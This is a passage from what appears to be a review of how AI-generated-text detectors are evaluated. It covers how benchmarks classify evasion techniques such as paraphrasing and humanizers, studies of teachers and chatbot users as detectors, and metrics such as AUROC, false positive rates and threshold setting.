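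The new distinction between paraphrasing and polishing is slight, because both have a model rewrite the text and only the instruction differs. The second-generator problem also remains, since Wu and colleagues ran every refinement in DetectRL-X through Qwen-Max, so a polished GPT-4o text has been through two generators.

Some kinds of text count as evasion in one benchmark and as an authorship class in another. In DetectRL, replacing a quarter of a machine text with human sentences is an attack, and the text keeps its machine label. PAN's collaboration contest had separate classes for deeply mixed text and for machine text that someone had humanized. PAN also uses "obfuscated" for human texts. Its 2025 test included 72 essays written before large language models existed, by volunteers who had tried to hide their personal style.

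Categories can also overlap within a single scheme. Teja and colleagues list paraphrasing separately from reordering, splitting and fusing sentences, but one of the paraphrasers in Stumbling Blocks does all of these. DetectRL classifies polishing as a paraphrase attack, but Wu and colleagues discuss it as evidence that prompt-based methods work. The choice affects their averages, because the attacks it classifies as prompt attacks lowered the average AUROC of statistical detectors by only 0.02, while polishing lowered it by 0.09. RAID avoids overlaps by applying one technique to each text, but an evader can combine several.

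Evaluators could avoid most of these conflicts by recording what was done to a text separately from why it was done. The record would start with a human author or a first generator, including its prompt and settings, and then list each later operation and the tool that performed it. Each evaluator could then decide which operations to report as attacks. MGTEVAL comes closest, since it stores the generation settings, the type of attack and a link to the original text. But Li and colleagues apply attacks only to machine texts, so the platform has no record of the same operations on human writing.

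### Room for new techniques

Lists of techniques go out of date quickly. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of about 16,000 texts with six "humanizing" attacks, including human editing and commercial tools, and lists 16 such tools on the market. None of the five schemes names commercial humanizers. Evaluators could classify them as paraphrasing in Stumbling Blocks or as sentence-level in Teja and colleagues' scheme, but either choice would be a guess, since one tool may change characters, words and sentences together.

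Classifying evasion techniques by stage accommodates new ones better than listing them does, because every technique acts before, during or after generation. Teja and colleagues' scheme covers only changes to finished text, so it has no place for an unusual prompt or decoding setting. Stumbling Blocks covers all three stages, but its four categories are narrower than the stages. For example, retraining a model to make its output harder to detect happens before generation but doesn't fit the prompting category.

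Bao and colleagues offer another way to classify texts, by content and expression. They write a text as T = C ∘ E, where C is its content (what it tells the reader) and E is its expression (how it does so). A humanized text keeps the machine's content but replaces the machine's expression with that of a different machine or a human. An evaluator can classify a tool this way without knowing how it works. The scheme assumes that evasion leaves the content largely intact, which is true of most paraphrasing but not of some other techniques. One of RAID's attacks scrambles the digits in numbers, and Teja and colleagues include a technique that replaces words with their antonyms, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

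PAN does not use a fixed list of evasion techniques. On its 2025 and 2026 pages, it warns entrants to expect unknown obfuscations, and teams in a companion contest called ELOQUENT submit new evasive texts each year. These texts keep the test current, but its coverage depends on what the teams choose to try.

### Whether a class predicts which detectors fail

A class is most useful to a buyer when a result for one technique in it holds for the rest. Wang and colleagues report the percentage of its normal AUROC that each detector kept under each category of attack, so 100% means no loss.

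| Share of normal AUROC kept | Editing | Paraphrasing | Prompting | Co-generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detectors, average | 52% | 62% | 91% | 33% |
| Trained classifiers, average | 77% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| OpenAI's larger classifier | 58% | 98% | 105% | 107% |
| DeBERTa classifier trained by Wang and colleagues | 104% | 81% | 99% | 64% |

The categories predict the failures of statistical detectors well, since all of these detectors did worst on co-generating and best on prompting. They predict the failures of trained classifiers much less well. OpenAI's classifier did worst on editing and best on co-generating, while DeBERTa did the reverse, so a buyer who knows only that a product is a classifier can't tell which categories it will handle badly.

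Sorting evasion techniques by the unit of text they change does not consistently predict how well they work. Teja and colleagues rank their levels from minor changes to the most sophisticated ones, and the performance of the four statistical detectors they tested fell in that order. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.985 on unaltered texts, 0.662 after a mixture of character changes, 0.609 after word changes and 0.553 after sentence changes. In DetectRL, by contrast, statistical detectors had an average AUROC of 0.62 on paraphrased texts but only 0.39 after perturbation, which mostly changes characters or words. The comparison is rough, because DetectRL's perturbation class includes a sentence-level technique and its changes may have been stronger.

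The order also doesn't hold for a classifier that Teja and colleagues trained on attacked texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.7% of texts with invisible characters and 43.5% of texts with look-alike letters, although both are character-level changes. It caught 51.2% of paraphrased texts. They conclude that such training protects against surface noise but not against rewriting that preserves meaning. The figure for look-alike letters doesn't fit that conclusion.

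Character and word changes need separate classes because *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that they defeat different families of detector. DetectRL's perturbation class and Stumbling Blocks' editing class each combine the two. DetectRL's scheme would also class all five of PAN's unusual writing instructions as prompt attacks, although one evaded most detectors and others had no significant effect.

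"Paraphrase" is also too broad a class. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that one pass through DIPPER no longer gets machine text past most detectors. It also cites a rewriter trained specifically for evasion. Detectors caught an average of 0.1% of that rewriter's texts at an FPR of 1%. Both tools paraphrase text after generation, so any of the five schemes would put them in the same class.

Most schemes record the type of a change but not its strength. Dugan and colleagues made only a small share of the possible changes in each text, to keep the attacks inconspicuous. Baidya and colleagues use a single technique, rewriting by a model, and grade it as none, light or heavy. Wang and colleagues grade strength in the most detail, with a "budget" that measures how much each attack changes or damages a text. They count character edits for editing, and use similarity to the original for paraphrasing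 and text quality for prompting and co-generating. These budgets allow fair comparisons within a category but not between categories, because nobody has established how many character edits equal a given loss of similarity.

Of the five schemes, Stumbling Blocks is the most useful for stating what a result covers, because it gives each technique's stage, unit and required access, and its budgets specify the technique's strength. Premise 6 of the argument for shared tests is that a detector's results carry over to other texts of the same class. In these studies, that holds only for narrow classes. A detection rate for "paraphrased text" is a fair guide to results on texts from the same paraphraser at a similar strength, but a weak guide to results on other paraphrased text.

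## Human readers as detectors: Abd-Elaal and colleagues

Teachers, editors and admissions staff also act as detectors, and researchers have tested them with methods as varied as those used on software. El-Sayed Abd-Elaal, Sithara Gamage and Julie Mills of the University of South Australia wrote two papers on the subject before ChatGPT existed.

### The 2019 paper

In 2019 Abd-Elaal, Gamage and Mills warned university teachers about "automatic article generators" in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool for Cheating Academic Integrity*. One such program, SCIgen, from 2005, writes complete but meaningless computer science papers by filling in sentence patterns from a fixed grammar. Another, Mathgen, produces mathematics papers. Both are free and can produce hundreds of papers in a few hours, but neither can write on a topic the user chooses. Keyword-driven tools such as Article Generator Pro can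 write on a chosen topic, using keywords, a word limit and a reference style that the user enters. According to the paper, tools of this kind draw on databases of published work and replace some words with synonyms, so plagiarism checkers find no match.

The paper gathers signs that a marker could look for:

- **Keywords.** In human papers, words from the title and abstract recur in the body, and authors overuse a few favourite words. Generators can't easily imitate either pattern.
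- **References.** Early SCIgen papers cited works that did not exist. Later tools fixed this, but their reference lists may draw on an oddly wide range of sources, or be longer than the student had time to read.
- **Ideas.** The grammar and formatting are flawless, but the basic ideas are missing or make no sense.

The paper gives no error rates for these signs. A student who cites widely and writes clean prose would show some of them. Abd-Elaal and colleagues concede that keyword patterns may not help with short texts.

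They also ran a small test, entering one set of keywords into Article Generator Pro and checking four sample passages with GLTR, a tool that shows how predictable each word is to a language model. GLTR indicated that all four were human writing. The samples read like human passages from the web with a few words swapped. In one, a newspaper's output "inclosed" some 300 reports, where the original presumably had "included". If the samples were made this way, they are mixed texts in which people chose most of the words. GLTR would then be largely right about the wording, though Abd-Elaal and colleagues treat the result as a failure. The test included no human passages, so it gives no false positive rate (FPR).

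### The 2022 paper

In *Assisting Academics to Identify Computer Generated Writing*, Abd-Elaal, Gamage and Mills (2022) explain the features of generated writing and examine whether academics can recognise it and whether training helps. In a case study, academics who knew nothing about article generators found the generators' output hard to identify. A survey indicated that a training session improved detection. The stated aim was to raise awareness among academics, and the paper is not presented as a benchmark or a classification of detectors.

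Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023) report in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* that participants in the 2022 study correctly identified samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 59.5% of the time. They call this only slightly better than chance.

Two other studies also happen to report 59.5%, but the three figures measure different things. Perkins and colleagues describe the GPT-2 figure as a detection rate, which can't be compared with chance without the FPR, because a reader who called every text machine-written would score 100%. In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), 59.5% is the overall accuracy of 28 faculty members on human and ChatGPT abstracts, after they had studied three labelled pairs. Matthews and Volpe (2023), in *Academics' perceptions of ChatGPT-generated written outputs*, describe a Danish study in which 183 health-service employees correctly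 picked the ChatGPT answer from pairs of answers 59.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What a reusable test would add

Matthews and Volpe printed their test texts in an appendix, so other researchers can repeat the test. The texts were two paragraphs by academics and two by ChatGPT. Sixteen education academics tried to identify the human text in each of two pairs, and they were right in 16 of 32 judgements. That is a small sample based on only two pairs, and a true success rate anywhere from about 34% to 66% would fit the result. The academics also gave the same reasons for right and wrong answers. They mentioned a text's "voice" 104 times in accurate judgements and 92 times in inaccurate ones.

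Training studies also need a control group, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a session from the effect of practice. In *ArguGPT* (2023), readers who had learned the answers to a first round did better in the second. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, randomly assigned participants to get feedback either after every text or only at the end. They concluded that feedback taught people to tell the texts apart and to judge their own ability more accurately.

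A detection rate without an FPR can also make training look more effective than it is, since training may only make readers more suspicious. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* reports accuracy on both AI-written and human-written text, and the rates below are calculated from those figures.

| | Machine abstracts caught | Human abstracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, no examples | 41.9% | 41.4% |
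| Faculty, with labelled examples | 57.1% | 38.8% |
| Researchers, no examples | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Researchers, with labelled examples | 61.1% | 43.7% |

The examples helped both groups catch more machine-written abstracts, but the researchers who saw examples wrongly flagged slightly more human-written ones. Even with examples, faculty members wrongly flagged more than a third of the human-written abstracts.

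Readers' accuracy also depends on the generator, and newer models are not always harder to detect. Perkins and colleagues cite a study in which readers were right 57.9% of the time on GPT-2 texts and 49.9% on texts from its successor, GPT-3. *ArguGPT* found instead that essays from more advanced models were easier to recognise. It suggests that readers expect machines to write well, so a poor machine essay confuses them. A result for GPT-2 is therefore a weak guide to how academics would do on a later model.

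### Academics and Turnitin

Perkins and colleagues tested academics during real marking in spring 2023. Their university in Southeast Asia used Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that had just added an AI detector. The researchers had GPT-4 write answers to 22 business assignments, using prompts meant to make detection harder, and submitted them under an invented student's name among 963 genuine papers. The 15 markers knew that test papers were coming and could see Turnitin's estimate of how much of each paper was AI-written.

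Turnitin found some AI content in 20 of the 22 papers, but the markers reported only 12 as suspected misconduct. They were more likely to report papers with higher Turnitin ratings, reporting eight of the 11 rated at least 70% AI-written and four of the 11 rated below 50%. In two of those four cases, the markers had recognised the paper as a test submission, so they may have reported it more because of the warning than because of the writing. They also failed to report one paper that Turnitin rated 100% AI-written.

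The 12 out of 22 is therefore the combined result of markers and software, and we can't tell from it how well either would do alone. The markers also reported some genuine papers, but Perkins and colleagues keep the number confidential. Even with that number, the false positive rate would be uncertain, because some of the students who wrote those papers may have used AI.

According to Turnitin, which sells detection software and so gains from doubts about human readers, the 72 linguistics experts tested by Casal and Kessler (2023) correctly identified AI-generated content 38.9% of the time. The experts did worse than guessing if this figure is their overall accuracy on a balanced set, but if it is the share of AI texts they caught, they may have been cautious and rarely labelled any text as AI-generated.

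### People who use chatbots to write

Readers who often use ChatGPT for writing did much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge whether 300 English articles were written by a human or a model. The 150 human-written articles came from eight American publications, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length.

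Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Russell and colleagues had noticed one of the five because of a near-perfect result on that batch and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. That reader's score on the first batch may therefore be too high, but the other four batches were new to all five.

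The table gives the share of machine articles caught in each batch and the FPR over all 150 human articles. The Pangram results come from its mode designed for humanized text.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
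| Reader 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 0.7% |

The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles. The vote was necessary because a single reader could be misled. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, used them often. Reader 3 had done as well as the others on the first three batches, so a result for "frequent chatbot users" as a group doesn't reliably predict how any one of them will do.

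The panel's lead over Pangram is also less certain than it looks in the table. Pangram wrongly flagged four human articles and the panel flagged none, but a panel with a true FPR of 2% would flag none of 150 articles about one time in 20. Russell and colleagues tested only polished American non-fiction, so their results don't show how the same people would do on student essays.

These results seem to conflict with Ramos's (2026) review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, which gathered 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well people recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. It concluded that people are generally unreliable, and only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. The studies were too different for Ramos to pool, and the count of two depends on how he measured uncertainty. He used the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each one judged, so two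 raters who recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy don't count as clearly better than chance. Most of the studies recruited people for their profession or their availability, such as surgeons, lecturers or online consumers, and Russell and colleagues' results suggest that experience of writing with chatbots matters more.

Ramos's review offers some support for Abd-Elaal and colleagues' emphasis on awareness. In a study of 21 women, participants identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they did not.

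### Readers and software on one scale

Russell and colleagues could put readers and software in one table because both judged the same articles and gave yes or no answers. They explain in a footnote that the usual measures for software, AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed FPR, are hard to obtain from people. Yes or no answers give only one detection rate and one FPR, with no threshold to adjust. People also read too few texts to measure detection at a low FPR. In a batch with 30 human-written articles, a single mistake gives an FPR of 3.3%, so a reader's detection rate can't be measured at an FPR of 1%.

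In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers each rated up to 100 real application essays on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Their ratings gave an AUROC of 0.70. If the essays were evenly split between human and AI, as the researchers intended, the ratings imply that the officers caught about 72% of AI essays and wrongly suspected about 34% of human ones.

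But GPTZero supplied the labels for these essays, so the AUROC measures how closely the officers agreed with GPTZero. Isley and colleagues say the officers did far worse than commercial detectors, but that claim can't be tested with their data. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT, so its "AI" labels are probably correct. Its "human" labels are less certain because it may miss AI essays, and an officer who rightly suspected one of those would be counted as wrong.

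The form of the question also has to match for accuracies to be comparable. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, report an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages for 19 native speakers with experience of language models. In 19 of their 21 test settings, the readers compared two or three texts, usually one human and one machine, the easiest of PAN's seven levels. In the two settings with single texts, accuracy was 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 80.0% on Russian academic summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the setting, though the types of text also differed.

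Some judgements can't be scored as right or wrong. In Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges chose the text they thought was human-written from pairs whose writers had all had access to a chatbot. The judges slightly preferred texts by writers who had been warned about AI detection, choosing them 54% of the time. Tabach's test gives a p-value well below 0.001, but it treats the 1,999 choices as independent when only 21 people wrote the texts.

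Newer language models can do much of what set human readers apart as detectors. Russell and colleagues valued human readers partly because they explain their verdicts, and found that GPT-4o and o1, prompted to act as detectors, mostly failed on humanized articles. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. The language models gave reasons with quotations. They also estimated the AI share of each text from 0 to 1, so evaluators can set a threshold as they would for detection software.

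The models are also far cheaper than a panel of readers. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for five opinions, while Desai and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents. Desai and colleagues compared the models with trained detectors but not with people, so it is unclear whether five frequent chatbot users would still match the best software on text from current generators.

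## How detection accuracy is measured

Even when evaluators agree on labels, generators and attacks, the measure they choose can change which detector ranks highest. Most measures start from four counts. In the earlier invented example, the detector caught 700 machine texts (true positives, TP), missed 300 (false negatives, FN), wrongly flagged 20 human texts (false positives, FP) and passed 980 (true negatives, TN). The true positive rate (TPR) is TP/(TP + FN), and the false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN).

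### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN), or 84% in the example. It gives false accusations and misses equal weight, so a detector that caught 980 of the machine texts but wrongly flagged 300 of the human ones would also score 84%. *Glimpse* (2024) notes that accuracy works well only when a test has equal numbers of each class. If nine in ten test texts are machine-written, a detector that flags everything scores 90%.

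F1 combines precision, TP/(TP + FP), with recall, which here is the same as the TPR. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the formula as F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which comes to 0.81 in the example. The formula leaves out true negatives, so correctly passing a human text doesn't directly raise the score. Flagging every text in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67. Nearly two thirds of the validation texts for PAN's contest are machine-written, so flagging all the texts would give just under 0.8. One of PAN's baselines, which compares texts by how well they compress, scores 0.812 on the same set.

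### AUROC

Accuracy and F1 describe a detector at one threshold, while AUROC summarises its scores at every threshold. An evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and plots the TPR against the FPR, which gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Comparing every machine text with every human text gives the same number:

AUROC = (1/(n₁n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢ > sⱼ]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of machine and human texts, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores. The bracket is 1 if machine text i scores higher than human text j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The integral in the 2023 survey has precision in place of the TPR, which would measure something else.

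AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of human and machine texts, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. A value below 0.5 means that human texts usually score higher than machine texts. The evaluator may have the score's direction backwards, but reversing it doesn't always help. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) fixed the direction before testing and found that a simple log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.03 on texts from GPT-OSS-20B and 0.78 on texts from the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Reversing the direction would raise the first to 0.97 but lower the second to 0.22.

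The main weakness of AUROC is that it weights all false positive rates equally, including those no school would accept. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted version, W-AUROC, which averages the TPR over all FPRs t with weights proportional to exp(−kt). It sets k = 20 ln 2, so the weight halves with every five percentage points of FPR. Half of the total weight then falls on FPRs below 5%, compared with 5% in ordinary AUROC. But only about 13% falls on FPRs below 1%, so a detector could still score well and be of little use at that level.

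### Detection at a fixed FPR

TPR at a fixed FPR is the highest TPR a detector reaches at any threshold that keeps the FPR at or below a target x, which is one point on the ROC curve. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) argues for it as the standard measure because a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts at a low FPR. One detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught fewer than 20% of them at an FPR of 1%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, makes it the primary measure and AUROC a secondary one for the same reason. Under some attacks, AUROC rises while TPR at an FPR of 1% falls.

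Results are comparable only if evaluators choose the same x, and they don't. Iyer and colleagues use 10% for NIST's contest, Dugan and colleagues use 5% for RAID, and *ARB* uses 1%. Some detectors can't reach a low target FPR. On RAID, ZeroGPT's FPR never fell below 16.9% at any threshold, so its figures in the 5% column don't correspond to a 5% FPR. This can happen when a detector gives many human texts its highest score, because no threshold can separate texts with the same score.

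TPR at a fixed FPR is also less stable than AUROC, because it depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* estimated this instability with a bootstrap, resampling the test texts with replacement 2,000 times and recomputing both measures each time. On the HART dataset, with 2,000 human texts, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.758, with a 95% interval from 0.743 to 0.773. Its TPR at a 5% FPR was 15.2%, with a 95% interval from 8.3% to 24.3%.

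### Brier score and C@1

The Brier score rates how close a detector's scores are to the truth, on a scale from 0 (certainly human) to 1 (certainly machine). Iyer and colleagues split it by class:

BrierT = (1/n₁) Σ (pᵢ − 1)², over the machine texts

BrierN = (1/n₀) Σ pᵢ², over the human texts

BS = λ·BrierT + (1 − λ)·BrierN

In these formulas pᵢ is the detector's score for text i, and λ is the share of machine texts among those the detector will process in use. Evaluators rarely know λ and usually set it to ½. Lower values are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets a BS of 0.25.

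The total can be low even when a detector fails on one class. In NIST's first round, one entry gave scores at or near 0 to both human summaries and GPT-3.5 summaries. Its BrierN is therefore close to 0 and its BrierT close to 1. With λ = ½ the total is about 0.5, which is clearly poor, but with λ = 0.01 it is about 0.01, which looks excellent. Iyer and colleagues sometimes also use BrierMax, the larger of the two parts, which is high for such a detector whatever λ is.

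A Brier score makes sense only if the detector's output is a probability. Binoculars, for example, returns a ratio, which an evaluator must first convert to a number between 0 and 1, so the Brier score partly reflects how good that conversion is. PAN reports the complement, 1 − BS, so a very good PAN score of 0.951 corresponds to 0.049 at NIST, where lower is better.

C@1 is a version of accuracy for detectors that may decline to answer. At PAN, a score of exactly 0.5 means that the detector can't decide. The usual formula is

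C@1 = (1/n)(n_c + n_u · n_c/n)

where n is the number of texts, n_c the number of correct answers and n_u the number left unanswered. Suppose a detector gets 60 of 100 texts right and 10 wrong, and leaves 30 undecided. Plain accuracy would be 60%, but C@1 is (60 + 30 × 0.6)/100 = 78%. PAN's page describes the measure a little differently, as giving non-answers the average accuracy of the remaining cases. Taken literally, that is the accuracy on answered texts alone, or 86% here, and a detector that answered a single text correctly would score 100%.

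C@1 doesn't record which texts the detector leaves undecided. It could decline to judge only human texts or only machine texts and get the same figure. PAN also reports F0.5u, which counts non-answers as false negatives:

F0.5u = 1.25·TP/(1.25·TP + 0.25·(FN + n_u) + FP)

F0.5u counts a false positive four times as heavily as a miss or a non-answer, so abstaining lowers the score slightly. C@1 gives credit for abstaining.

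### How common machine text is

Neither TPR nor FPR gives a university the figure it needs most, which is the chance that a flagged essay is machine-written. That also depends on λ:

precision = λ·TPR/(λ·TPR + (1 − λ)·FPR)

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that has a TPR of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.01. *Attacking Only Half the Data* measured roughly these rates for Binoculars on unaltered RAID texts. The table shows how the results change as machine-written essays become rarer.

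| Machine-written essays | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,700 | 50 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 740 | 90 | 89.2% | 96.5% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 | 42.8% | 98.8% | 0.54 |

If 1% of the essays are machine-written, most of the flagged students wrote their own work. Accuracy is still at its highest, because most of the essays are human-written and the detector passes nearly all of those. A detector that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99%. With these error rates, half of the flags are correct when about 1.3% of the essays are machine-written.

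Universities seldom know λ, but they could try to estimate it from the share of essays flagged, since λ = (flagged share − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). In the last row the detector flags 173 essays, or 1.73%, so the formula gives the correct λ of 1% if the FPR is exactly 1%. But an FPR of 1.73% would produce the same number of flags with no machine-written essays. The test behind the example can't rule out an FPR that high, because Binoculars wrongly flagged 6 of 720 human texts, which is compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.8%.

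### MGTEVAL

Li and colleagues released their MGTEVAL platform in April 2026. Users run it from a web page or the command line. Its first two parts build the dataset and apply attacks, such as deletion or humanizing, to the machine-written texts in the test set.

The third part prepares the 26 detectors. Some are classifiers that MGTEVAL trains on the labelled texts. Others compute a statistic, and training them consists of converting that statistic into a probability.

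The fourth part scores the detectors on accuracy, F1, AUROC and the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, along with running time and memory use. It can also report an attack success rate, which is how often an attack reverses a verdict that was correct on the clean text.

MGTEVAL uses logistic regression to convert a raw statistic s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(αs + β))), with α and β fitted to the labels of the training texts. This puts detectors with very different scales on a common scale. If α is positive, the conversion leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it affects accuracy and F1 but not AUROC. MGTEVAL then keeps one threshold per detector for both clean and attacked texts, so if an attack makes a detector miss more texts, the loss shows up in the results.

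Li and colleagues tested the platform on 2,000 texts, half human texts from an earlier contest and half written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used 1,600 texts for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Their published results cover only clean text, so they don't show how the 12 attacks affect the 26 detectors. The table lists seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
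|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer (trained classifier) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.99% | 100% | 99% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 90.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% | 85% | 80% |
| TOCSIN | 59.0% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 79% | 0% |
| Lastde | 88.5% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 32% | 3% |
| GLTR | 90.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% | 20% | 1% |
| NPR | 50.0% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 3% | 0% |
| Entropy | 72.5% | 69.6% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde have almost equal accuracy, F1 and AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT catches 85% of machine texts and Lastde catches 32%. If the test set had 100 texts of each class, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that, at the thresholds MGTEVAL chose, Fast-DetectGPT caught 88 machine texts and wrongly flagged 7 human ones, while Lastde caught 86 and wrongly flagged 9. With only one false flag allowed, Fast-DetectGPT would catch 3 fewer machine texts and Lastde 54 fewer.

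TOCSIN's scores separate the two classes well, but its threshold is poorly placed, so it caught 98 machine texts but also wrongly flagged 80 of the 100 human ones. NPR's accuracy of 50% and F1 of 66.7% are what a detector gets by flagging every text. Entropy reached an accuracy of 72.5% despite an AUROC of 18%, probably because of the logistic conversion. The low AUROC means that its raw score usually ranks human texts above machine texts, but a negative α in the conversion would reverse that order.

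Longformer's near-perfect result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other texts, because its training and test texts came from the same human source and the same generator. Li and colleagues also warn that their uniform settings can produce results that differ from those in a detector's original paper. They ran every statistical detector that needs a scoring model on GPT-Neo-125M, which is very small. Binoculars, for example, normally uses a pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

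The platform makes comparisons fairer within one experiment, but not between users who choose different texts. Its most useful contribution to a common method is the use of a single threshold for each detector.

### How many human texts a claim needs

The test is too small to support the precision of the last column in MGTEVAL's results. With about 100 human texts, the FPR can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, so a limit of 0.1% means no false positives and a limit of 1% means at most one. If the thresholds for these columns come from the test scores, as is common, a single human text explains why Lastde falls from 32% to 3%. For TOCSIN, a single human text scored at least as high as every machine text. A different set of 100 human texts could easily have given different figures.

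The comparison at 1% is fragile for the same reason, but larger tests support it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* used 720 human texts to set each threshold and the same scoring model for both detectors. Lastde had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.840 against 0.828), but at an FPR of 1% it caught 41% of machine texts, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 69%.

A detector that flags none of 100 human texts could plausibly still have a false positive rate (FPR) of 3%. If the texts are independent, a detector with a true FPR of f flags none of n human texts with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% for f = 3% and n = 100. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or about 3,000 human texts with no false positives. With one false positive, the requirement rises to about 4,700. GPTZero wrongly flagged about four of 1,500 human texts, which is compatible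 with a true FPR of up to about 0.6%, more than twice the rate it reports.

Setting a threshold takes even more texts than checking one. For *IdeaLens*, a detector that judges whether a text's ideas came from an AI, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 80,000 human texts, 10,000 from each of eight formats such as news and blogs. They set a threshold only where they expected at least 25 false positives. With 25, chance alone shifts the FPR by about a fifth in either direction. Under this rule, a threshold for an FPR of 1% needs 2,500 human texts, and one for 0.1% needs 25,000. At an FPR of 1%, the 720 texts in *Attacking Only Half the Data* would produce only about seven false positives, and few academic studies use as many texts as *IdeaLens*.

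### Where the threshold comes from

The same detector can have very different error rates depending on the texts an evaluator uses to set its threshold. The best way to predict the error rates users will see is to set the threshold on human texts that aren't part of the test, then keep it fixed. *Attacking Only Half the Data* split its human texts into two halves of 720, set the threshold at the score that 99% of the first half fell below, and counted false positives on the second half. Across its nine detectors, the false positive rate (FPR) was 1.1% on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL, close to the target of 1%. This method needs no machine texts, and because the threshold is fixed before the test, evaluators can see when the FPR misses the target.

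A threshold set this way works only for texts like those used to set it. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* chose thresholds for eight detectors at a target FPR of 5%, using 2,000 human texts from a collection called GEN. The FPR stayed between 3.5% and 5.4% on other GEN texts, but ranged from 3.9% to 30.2% on the English texts of DetectRL-X. The table compares these results with each detector's TPR when the evaluator sets the threshold on the DetectRL-X texts themselves. CPD is the paper's own detector.

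| Detector on DetectRL-X | FPR, threshold from GEN | TPR, threshold from GEN | TPR, threshold from the test texts (FPR at most 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.9% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| Binoculars | 30.2% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| CPD | 7.0% | 70.4% | 65.6% |

With the GEN threshold, Binoculars catches 57% of machine texts but also falsely flags three in ten human writers. When its false positive rate (FPR) is held to 5%, it catches 9% of the same texts. An evaluator who published either detection rate without its FPR would mislead readers.

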